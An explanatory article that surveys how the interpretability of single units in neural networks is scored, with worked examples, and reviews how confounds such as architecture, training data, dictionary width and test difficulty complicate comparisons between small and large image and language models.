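# Confounds in comparing unit interpretability between neural networks of different sizes

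## What does it mean to score the interpretability of a unit?

A unit is a single component of a neural network, and its interpretability is the degree to which someone can say what it responds to. In an image classifier, for example, a unit that responds to little besides curves is more interpretable than one that responds to a jumble no short description fits. An interpretability score measures how well a person or a language model can predict a unit's activity from an explanation or from a few example inputs. Several groups have compared these scores between small and large networks, and their results range from no effect of size to a steep fall as size increases. Interpreting these results requires knowing what was scored and how.

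### What counts as a unit

A unit is the component of the network being tested, most often a neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function (commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) and outputs a single number, its activation. Many image networks apply one set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a map of responses called a channel. Researchers usually treat the channel as one unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, average over the map so that each channel has one activation per image. They count roughly seven thousand units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014.

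Not every number inside a network makes a sensible unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for places where the architecture makes the coordinates special, usually because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream of a transformer (the running total that the layers of a language model read from and add to) has no such special coordinates. An engineer could rotate it, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. What coordinate 17 of that stream means therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation.

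Even actual neurons can be hard to describe. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) cites, is a neuron in Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemanticity directly lowers a unit's score, because someone who expects this neuron to respond only to cats won't predict its response to cars.

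### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and the explanation assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the layer's activation is the sum of xᵢWᵢ over all features.

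Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

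Features that are usually absent can share dimensions with few errors. Suppose five features share a plane, with their directions 72 degrees apart as in a regular pentagon. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, it reads 1, its two neighbours read about 0.31, and the other two read about −0.81. A ReLU with a small negative offset then zeroes every reading except feature 1's. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, they each read only 0.19, while feature 2, which sits between them and is absent, reads 0.62, so the network picks out the wrong feature. If each feature occurs independently on a tenth of inputs, two or more coincide only about 8% of the time, compared with 81% if each occurs on half of them. Larger spaces can fit more features per dimension, because the number of nearly perpendicular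 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in toy networks but left open how far it applies to real ones. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata instead attributes the messy neurons of Inception v1 to ordinary faults of architecture, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues take a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) but allow that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review.

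Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a single feature. Cammarata's new reading is that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron responded to one feature all along, and the earlier explanation of it was bad. A low interpretability score is consistent with both a neuron that responds to several unrelated features and a neuron that responds to one poorly described feature.

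### Dictionary features

If features share neurons, one remedy is to stop scoring neurons and look for the feature directions themselves. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active directions at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, ran a language model over a large body of text, saved the activation vector x at one layer for every token (tokens are the words and word-pieces a language model reads), and trained the autoencoder on those vectors. It computes

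c = ReLU(Mx + b), then x̂ = Mᵀc,

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction x̂. The second penalises the total of the coefficients c, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Each row of M is a dictionary feature, and the matching entry of c is that feature's activation. A dictionary feature thus has one number per token, just as a neuron does, and the same scoring methods apply to both.

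Two things about these units matter for comparisons. First, the researcher chooses how many there are, because the dictionary width is a multiple R of the length of x and nothing in the subject model (the network whose units are being explained) fixes R. Second, the dictionary only approximates the activations, and whatever it misses never gets a score. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning that it predicted text noticeably worse. It is also not settled that language models need a dictionary, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found ordinary neurons to be as sparse a basis as dictionary features.

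### The two-choice task

A hypothetical unit in a language model activates on the names of court cases, such as "Harlow v. Dent", but not on other legal prose. How would one score its interpretability?

One way to score a unit's interpretability is to test whether people can learn from examples what activates it. Zimmermann and colleagues ran such a test on nine image models. One side of the screen shows a participant nine images that activate the unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new images, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strong set. Thirty people judged each unit. The score is the share of correct answers. Guessing should give 0.5, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can score above 0.5 with almost no information about the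 unit.

The published task uses pictures, but passages of text would also work. For the legal unit, the strong set would be nine extracts full of case names, and the weak set would be nine extracts from texts such as recipes and match reports. The two new passages might be a paragraph from a judgment and a hotel review. If 27 of 30 participants choose the judgment, the unit scores 0.9. Participants don't have to put the pattern into words or identify it exactly. A participant who thinks the unit responds to "legal stuff" will still choose the judgment.

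The choice of images also limits what the score covers. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the strong examples from the 180 images that activated a unit most strongly, and the strong test images from the next 20. A high score on that test concerns the unit's most extreme responses among those to more than a million images.

### Explain and simulate

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so when the network being studied is a language model, other language models now do most of the work. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes its three roles. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, contains the neuron to be explained. The explainer is given passages with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation. The simulator is given only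 that explanation and a new passage, and predicts the activation on each token. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

Cunningham and colleagues give their version of the recipe in enough detail to follow. They measured a feature's activation on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each and rescaled it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 saw five of the twenty strongest fragments and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five more strong fragments and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s over those 640 tokens:

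r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a simulator with no useful information should get about 0. The test includes fragments that strongly activate the feature because one that fires rarely might not fire at all in a small random sample.

Here is the invented unit on one short sentence, with two possible explanations.

| | The | court | in | Harlow | v. | Dent | reversed | it | r |
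|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "names of court cases" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Simulated from "legal language" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.56 |

The simulator guessed 8 where the true activations were 4, 9 and 7, but this lowered its score only slightly, because correlation ignores overall scale and rewards having the ups and downs in the right places. The vaguer explanation lowers the score much more. Real scores can be far lower. One of the dictionary features in Cunningham and colleagues' study scores 0.19, even though its explanation, "legal terms and court case references", sounds clear. Neurons did poorly too. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper by Bills and colleagues, reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200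 neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or more.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a stricter test than correlation, in which the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the subject model's output changed. That test took too much computation to run widely, and correlation tracked it reasonably well.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a lot of work from the scorer, and much of that work is irrelevant if a unit is inactive on nearly every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

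In detection, the scorer takes the explanation and a handful of passages and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in each passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the feature fired and 100 on which it did not. They sampled the first 100 evenly from weak to strong activations. For the legal unit, the scorer should predict that the unit fires in the judgment but not in the recipe. Predicting that it also fires in a law school's prospectus, which contains no case names, counts as an error.

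In fuzzing, the scorer is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are right. For the sentence above, it should answer yes if "Harlow v. Dent" is marked and no if "reversed it" is marked. In both tests half the correct answers are yes, so guessing gives about 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues attached explanations to features at random, the median score was 0.51. Some later work, including *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), reports the area under a curve instead of accuracy. This is roughly the chance that the scorer ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing also gives 0.5.

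These tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 70B costs about $590 for detection and $3,600 for simulation. The tests are also easier, so a bad explanation can still score well. For example, random passages are rarely about law, so a scorer given the explanation "legal language" would do nearly as well at detection as one given "names of court cases".

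Different scoring methods can give the same unit very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on web addresses containing query parameters. It scores 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only has to recognise that the marked text is a web address, but 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator has to identify which parts of the address activate the feature. Another feature, whose explanation was verbs linking a subject to additional information, scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because the explanation identifies the right kind of word but does little to narrow down which passages activate the feature. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. "Interpretability score" therefore refers to several different measurements, and scores from different methods cannot be compared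 directly.

### Size, and what comes along with it

"Size" is also ambiguous. It can mean the number of parameters (the weights a network learns), the width of its layers, its depth in layers, or the amount of data it trained on, and developers with more computing power tend to increase all of these. In the Pythia family of language models, Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, while Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a stream 1,024 wide. Each layer has four neurons for each number in the stream, so the smaller model has 12,288 neurons and the larger has 98,304. Sparse autoencoders with R = 2 (two dictionary features for each number in the stream) have 1,024 features per layer in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger. All Pythia sizes trained on the same text, but comparisons across families don't hold training data constant. The nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues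 tested range from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They also differ in architecture, and some trained on about a million images while others trained on 400 million.

Suppose a town finds that pupils at its large school get better exam marks than pupils at its small one. If the large school's teachers set easier papers, the town can't tell from the marks whether size matters. The easier papers are a confound, which is something other than size that differs between the things compared, or between the tests, and changes the result. If instead the large school gets better marks because it can afford a specialist physics teacher, size does affect marks, through the teacher. The teacher is a mediator, and a statistician who adjusted for having one would remove part of the effect the town wanted to measure.

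Comparisons between networks can involve both confounds and mediators. The choice of explainer is a confound if a researcher uses a strong one on a small model and a weak one on a large model, because the large model will then score lower whatever its units are like. Superposition might be a mediator. Zimmermann and colleagues gave it as a reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret, because fewer features have to share a unit when more units are available. Some differences can be either. Dictionary width is a confound if the researcher just happened to use a wider dictionary for the larger model, but if the larger model contains more features and needs the wider dictionary to represent them, part of the resulting difference in scores is an effect of size.

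## What have comparisons across model sizes found?

Published comparisons have found different results. People understood units in large image models about as well as units in small ones. Explanation scores for neurons in language models fell steeply with size in one set of experiments and rose with width in another. Scores for dictionary features rose with size in one model family, but they also did so when the networks had random weights. In almost every comparison, something besides size also changed.

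### Nine image models and human judges

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had two reasons to expect scale to make image models easier to understand. Larger models have less need for superposition, and models trained on more images make decisions more like a person's, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognise. They ran the two-choice task on about 84 units from each of nine models, 767 units in all. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

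The models averaged about 0.8 with photographs as the examples, and most differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest of the nine, and ConvNeXt-B, the largest, scored lower than GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but their interpretability scores showed no matching trend.

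ConvNeXt-B has thirteen times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, but its building blocks, depth and training recipe also differ. If size had raised the score by 0.05 and the newer architecture had lowered it by 0.05, the comparison would have shown no effect of size. The study therefore shows only that the larger models people built were no easier to understand, not that size has no effect.

Some pairs among the nine models are better matched. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 share a design and differ mainly in the width of their layers. ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, each appear in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a far larger set of pictures from the web. The second version was also trained on a different task, matching pictures to captions, so the two versions differ in more than the amount of data. None of these pairs showed a practically relevant gap in interpretability,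 but the study's sample was planned to detect gaps of ten percentage points and could have missed smaller ones.

Training did affect the results in a second version of the test, which replaced the example photographs with synthetic images generated to activate the unit strongly. These images helped people less than photographs did for every model. But a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images (pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier) did significantly better than the ordinary ResNet-50, which is the same size, and better than every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet.

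### Hundreds of image models and an automated judge

Nine models are too few to separate size from everything that comes with it, and human judges are too expensive for many more. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that predicts how similar two pictures look to a person. For each new image q, their method computes

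Δ(q) = (mean similarity to the strong examples) − (mean similarity to the weak examples).

If q₊ is the image that activates the unit strongly and q₋ the one that activates it weakly, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

p = σ(α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α is a constant fitted to human answers. For example, q₊ might have a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, which gives Δ = 0.3. If q₋ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, its Δ is −0.1. The difference is positive, so the method favours the right image. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

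This score's averages for whole models correlated at 0.98 with the human averages. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers would allow. The researchers also used the score to pick out the easiest and hardest units in two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units scored about 0.95 in most models, so the averages differed mainly because of the worst units. In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two clusters, the lower one just above the chance level of 0.5. For example, a network in which 90% of units score 0.9 and 10% score 0.5 averages 0.86. If 20% score 0.5 instead, the average falls to 0.82, although most units still score 0.9.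 A lower model average therefore doesn't show that units in general are harder to understand.

The paper relates these scores to accuracy rather than to the number of parameters. More accurate models tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Larger models are often more accurate, but newer architectures and more training data also raise accuracy, so the correlation can't be attributed to size alone. The researchers also found a negative relation within a single network of fixed size, which is a reason to doubt that differences in size are needed to produce it. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and scored it after each one. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy kept rising. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that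 people find harder to decode.

The paper also lists the models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability, including three that are closely matched. Two sizes of a design called CAFormer, trained on the same data, have interpretability scores of 0.870 (small) and 0.864 (large). The large one scores 0.870 when trained without the extra pre-training data, so the extra size and the extra data each go with a drop of 0.006. The direction of these differences means little, because a model can be on the list only if every more accurate model scores lower. The fact that the differences are small is more informative, though three models are a very small sample.

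The one result that seems to favour size is that, within a network, wider layers tended to have more interpretable units. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation was 0.94 after the researchers averaged the layers into five groups, but only 0.26 across individual layers. They caution that width may be correlated with other factors, such as a layer's position in the network. A difference between layers of the same network also doesn't show that a wider network would have more interpretable units than a narrower one.

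### Neurons in language models

Early results for language models were much less encouraging. In 2023, OpenAI varied the size of the subject model, the explainer and the simulator, and found that explanation scores fell as the subject model grew. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet". Scores were already low in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its average neuron scored 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused OpenAI's data.

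OpenAI suggested that the method might do badly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. Scores did fall with depth inside GPT-2 XL. Larger language models usually have more layers, so depth might explain most of the fall in scores with size. OpenAI also found that it could raise scores by training models with different activation functions, an architectural change that doesn't require changing their size.

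In the same year, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with features rather than neurons. They chose a feature, such as "this text is in French" or "this is Python code", and asked how many neurons it takes to detect it. To find out, they used a sparse probe, a simple classifier that takes only k neurons in a layer as input. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron tracks the feature.

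*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes to test how neurons represent over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but the pattern varied by feature. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as the model grew, some split into finer features with their own neurons, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern. All seven models belong to one family, which removes the differences in architecture and training data that confound the vision comparisons. However, larger models still have more neurons, so the probe has more candidates from which to pick the best.

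This result and OpenAI's can both be right. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 neurons in a small layer each track one clear feature, as do 400 of the 16,000 neurons in a large layer. Someone searching for features would find four times as many dedicated neurons in the large layer and report that interpretability rises with size. Someone drawing neurons at random would find a clear one 5% of the time in the small layer and 2.5% of the time in the large one, and report that interpretability falls with size.

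*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares versions of one language model at 1, 4 and 32 times a base width. For each version, GPT-4o-mini explained 100 randomly chosen neurons and then did the detection test on 20 new passages per neuron. Accuracy rose with width, from 0.565 (barely above chance) at the base width to 0.605 at 4 times and 0.667 at 32 times.

The newer comparison found the opposite trend from OpenAI's, but it widened a single design, whereas OpenAI compared models of different sizes. Multiplying the width by 32 raised the score by about 0.10. A sparse version at that width, built to be interpretable, scored another 0.20 higher, at 0.866. A comparison between a small ordinary model and a large sparse one would therefore show a rise of about 0.30, with two thirds of it due to the sparse design.

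Models with interpretability built in can also become more interpretable as they scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained two families of models with an added module of human-readable concepts, across a thousandfold range of computing power. All four of its interpretability measures improved with compute. These measures concern the added module, so they don't show whether the neurons of an ordinary model become clearer. Compute also depends on both model size and the amount of training text, so a trend with compute doesn't isolate the effect of size.

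### Dictionary features within one family

Even within a model family, which offers the fairest comparison, a trend across sizes can be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the same Llama model throughout to explain the features and score them by fuzzing, and the scores rose with model size.

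Scores also rose with size when the researchers replaced the weights of the Pythia models with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, so learning can't explain the increase. The test could still detect an absence of structure, because scores dropped to near chance when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector as its input.

Heap and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries are responsible. They gave every autoencoder 64 features for each dimension of the residual stream, so the dictionaries had 32,768 features for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. A wider dictionary can divide the activations into more specific features, which may be easier to recognise. They also varied the choice of layers, using every layer in the smallest models, every second layer in Pythia-1B and every fourth in Pythia-6.9B. Researchers who studied only trained models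 would have found a steady rise within a single family and probably attributed it to size.

Trained networks scored clearly higher than random ones in the smallest models, but the gap was narrower in the largest. Interpretability therefore falls with size if it is measured by how far training raises the score above a random network's, even though the raw score rises.

In another pair from one family, the gap between the two sizes depended on how hard the test was. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes detection scores for 100 randomly chosen dictionary features in each of several models. When the inactive passages were random, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.832 and Gemma-2-9B 0.833 in one set of results, and 0.806 and 0.801 in another. When the inactive passages were harder to tell from active ones, the larger model scored lower, with 0.708 for the 2B model and 0.675 for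 the 9B in one set, and 0.695 and 0.680 in the other. The models also differ in training data, since Google trained the 9B model on about four times as much text.

The same paper shows that adding a second model family can change the apparent effect of size. In another set of scores with the harder passages, Pythia-1.4B gets 0.665, Gemma-2-2B gets 0.705 and Gemma-2-9B gets 0.675. The score rises from Pythia-1.4B to Gemma-2-2B, then falls for the larger Gemma model. But Gemma is also a newer generation of model than Pythia, with different training data and a different architecture, so the rise may not be due to size.

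*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) held dictionary width constant at 16,384 features for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and examined whether explanations of features still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. The main pattern was the same at all three sizes. This is evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on size, but the overall level of interpretability could still change with size.

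*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports that self-interpretation improves clearly with size across four Qwen-2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model used a small trained adapter to describe the topic that one of its own activation vectors represents. Because larger models are better at nearly everything, the researchers also had each model describe the topics directly, without naming them. This ability levelled off at an intermediate size, while self-interpretation kept improving. But the same network was both the subject and the explainer, so the improvement may have come from clearer activations in the larger models or from their being better at reading them.

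### Architecture mistaken for size

A forum post titled *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, with Gemma 2 9B. It reports that specialised dictionary features respond more to syntax than to meaning in both models, and that grouping by meaning emerges in Gemma's later layers. The models come from different companies and generations, so the second finding could be due to differences other than size.

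*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models, from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters. The components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. Venkatesh disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's performance on a task. A low count means that the model relies mostly on a few heads for that task, which makes the circuit easier to find.

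One task was to continue a repeated random sequence. Pythia-1.4B needed 22 heads disabled and Pythia-6.9B needed 28. The Qwen2.5 models needed 2, 6 and 6, from smallest to largest. The count rises modestly within each family. That fits *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which found that circuits tend to grow with the model even though the algorithm they implement stays much the same. Comparing models from different families can suggest that larger models are simpler or more complex, depending on the pair, since the count drops from 22 to 6 between Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B but rises from 2 to 28 between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-6.9B.

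Venkatesh attributes the gap to grouped-query attention. In standard attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own keys and values, the numbers that determine which tokens it reads and what it copies from them. In Qwen2.5, several heads share one set (seven in Qwen2.5-7B), so disabling a set disrupts all of them. Some of the apparent simplicity might therefore come from disrupting more heads at once. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the study can't establish that attention is the cause. Establishing that would require matched models trained with and without shared sets.

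The choice of test questions also produced a false trend. Venkatesh first tested three Pythia models on factual questions, such as the capital of France, using only the facts each model knew. The number of heads needed fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as model size increased. But the larger models knew more facts, including harder ones, so the models were tested on different questions. On the 84 facts that all three models knew, the numbers were 135, 50 and 93, from the smallest model to the largest.

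The table below sets out the main comparisons. "Rise" means that the larger models were easier to interpret by the study's own measure.

| Study | What it compared | Reported direction | What varied with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | Units in nine image models, 6.8 to 89 million parameters | No benefit | Architecture, training data, training method |
| Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) | Units in 835 image models | Lower scores in more accurate models | Accuracy stood in for size; architecture and training data also varied |
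| OpenAI (2023) | Neurons in language models of several sizes | Steep fall | Probably the number of layers |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons in Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Rise on average, mixed across features | Depth, number of neurons to choose from |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Neurons in one design, 1 to 32 times the base width | Rise | Number of neurons |
| Heap and colleagues | Dictionary features in Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Rise, also with random weights | Dictionary width, share of layers sampled |
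| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Dictionary features in Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | Level on an easy test, fall on a harder one | Depth, amount of training text |
| *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* | Activation vectors in Qwen-2.5, 7 to 72 billion | Rise | The explainer |
| Venkatesh | Circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5, 160 million to 7 billion | No consistent trend; large gap between families | Between families: attention design, training data, tokenizer, recipe |

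## What should be compared when one model has many more units and features?

Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 neurons, about 43 times as many as Pythia-70M. When unit counts differ this much, "more interpretable" could mean that the average unit scores higher, that more units pass some threshold, that the passing units cover more of what the model represents, or that more concepts on a fixed list have a unit that clearly matches them. These measures can rank the same two models differently.

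### One pair of models, several answers

Suppose a small model has 10,000 units and represents 20,000 features, while a large model has 100,000 units and represents 200,000 features. A unit passes if it scores at least 0.8. In the small model 40% of units pass, and in the large model 25% do. Assume that each passing unit captures one feature and that no two capture the same one.

The mean score also depends on the units that fail. For example, passing units might average 0.9 in both models, while failing units average 0.5 in the small model and 0.6 in the large one. A researcher might also list 100 common concepts and find a clear unit for 60 of them in the small model and 85 in the large one.

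| Measure | Small model | Large model | Direction with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.66 | 0.675 | Slight rise |
| Number of units that pass | 4,000 | 25,000 | Rise |
| Share of units that pass | 40% | 25% | Fall |
| Share of features covered | 20% | 12.5% | Fall |
| Concepts found, out of 100 | 60 | 85 | Rise |

Which row matters depends on the goal. A researcher who wants to find the unit for medical advice should look at the last row. An auditor who wants to know whether the model represents anything dangerous needs coverage, and will also care about the number of unexplained units, which is 6,000 in the small model and 75,000 in the large one.

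Shares and counts also move in opposite directions in real models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep on each token to prevent its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families showed the same pattern. These figures measure how many neurons a model uses, not whether anyone can understand them. Still, someone explaining a single prediction would have about twenty times as many neurons to examine in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

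### The unknown number of features

Coverage is probably the measure that most people have in mind when they ask whether researchers can understand a whole model. It is also the hardest to compute. If a model has N units, a share P of them pass, and the model represents F features, then

coverage = P × N / F,

as long as each passing unit captures a different feature. In the example F/N is 2 for both models, so coverage is half the pass rate. If the large model represented 100,000 features instead of 200,000, its coverage would be 25%, which is higher than the small model's. The break-even point is 125,000 features. Whether coverage rises or falls with size therefore depends on F, and nobody knows F for any real language model.

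The comparison is difficult partly because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as one feature. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the neurons broadly understandable at every size, but coarser in the smaller models. A small model might have one neuron for cars where a large one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Both models cover "car" if it is one feature, but if each kind of car is a feature, the large model represents more features and covers more of them. The pass rate is about the same in both models under either definition.

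Even with a definition, someone would have to find all the features, including very rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there must be more features than neurons. For example, GPT-3 probably contains information about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). If each person counts as a feature, that gives a rough lower bound, but no estimate. Linsefors (2026) disputes their premise in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepting that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but doubting that it occurs among the neurons. One reason Linsefors gives is that a method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there were neurons.

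Counting dictionary features doesn't make models of different sizes comparable, because the researcher chooses the number of features. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* also points out that even a dictionary with no reconstruction error, at a fixed level of sparsity, could have had different features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues trained a second dictionary for each of six image models, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as found again if some feature in the new dictionary pointed in a roughly similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.5). Between 50% and 84% of features met this fairly lenient standard, depending on the model.

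### Features per neuron

The ratio of features to neurons (F/N) matters even when comparing only mean scores, because in a layer with more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, which lowers their scores.

A larger model has more neurons, but they are less crowded only if the number of features grows by a smaller factor than the number of neurons. Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and 20,000 features, and a larger one has 100,000 neurons. If the larger model represents 120,000 features, the number of features per neuron falls from 2 to 1.2. If it represents 500,000, the number rises to 5.

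There is some reason to expect a larger model to have many new features. Gurnee and colleagues cite the hypothesis that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction, so larger models add a long tail of rarer ones. Rare features can also share neurons with fewer errors than common ones. A larger model might therefore have cleaner neurons for common features and more crowded neurons for everything else, and a random sample of neurons would mix the two.

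The ratio may therefore mediate the effect of size on interpretability scores, but no one can measure how much it contributes to a trend, because F is unknown. We also can't infer a high ratio from low scores. As Gurnee and colleagues note, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, but the features lie along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

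### A fixed list of concepts

One way to compare models without knowing F is to choose the concepts in advance and look for the same ones in every model. Network Dissection, an early method for image networks, compared each unit with a set of concepts that people had labelled in pictures, and ranked networks by how many units matched one. Colin and colleagues object that a unit counts as a failure if it responds to something clear that isn't in the labelled set.

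The main example for language models is still the 2023 probing study of seven Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues. For each feature, they trained probes on 256 neurons, then on progressively fewer, down to one, to see how many neurons it takes to detect the feature. In Pythia-1B, for example, three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases could together identify "social security" almost perfectly.

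Larger models tended to need fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied widely between kinds of feature. Programming languages and facts about people (such as their occupation) became easier to detect from a few neurons as the models grew. Parts of speech and two-word phrases became hardly any easier or harder to detect, perhaps because even small models learn them. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. A comparison that tests mostly facts would therefore show a clearer benefit from size than one that tests mostly grammar.

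Fixed lists can also penalise a large model for being more precise. Gurnee and colleagues' example is text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for it, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting on the internet. They scored probes with F1, which combines precision p (the share of the probe's detections that are right) and recall r (the share of true cases that it detects):

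F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

If the small model's neuron fires on all capitalised text and nothing else, its F1 is 1. Suppose each of the large model's three neurons fires on exactly a third of capitalised text and on nothing else. Each then has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5. All three neurons have a good explanation, but the large model scores half as high by this measure. Adding the narrower concepts to the list would fix this case, but could penalise the small model for distinctions it never learned.

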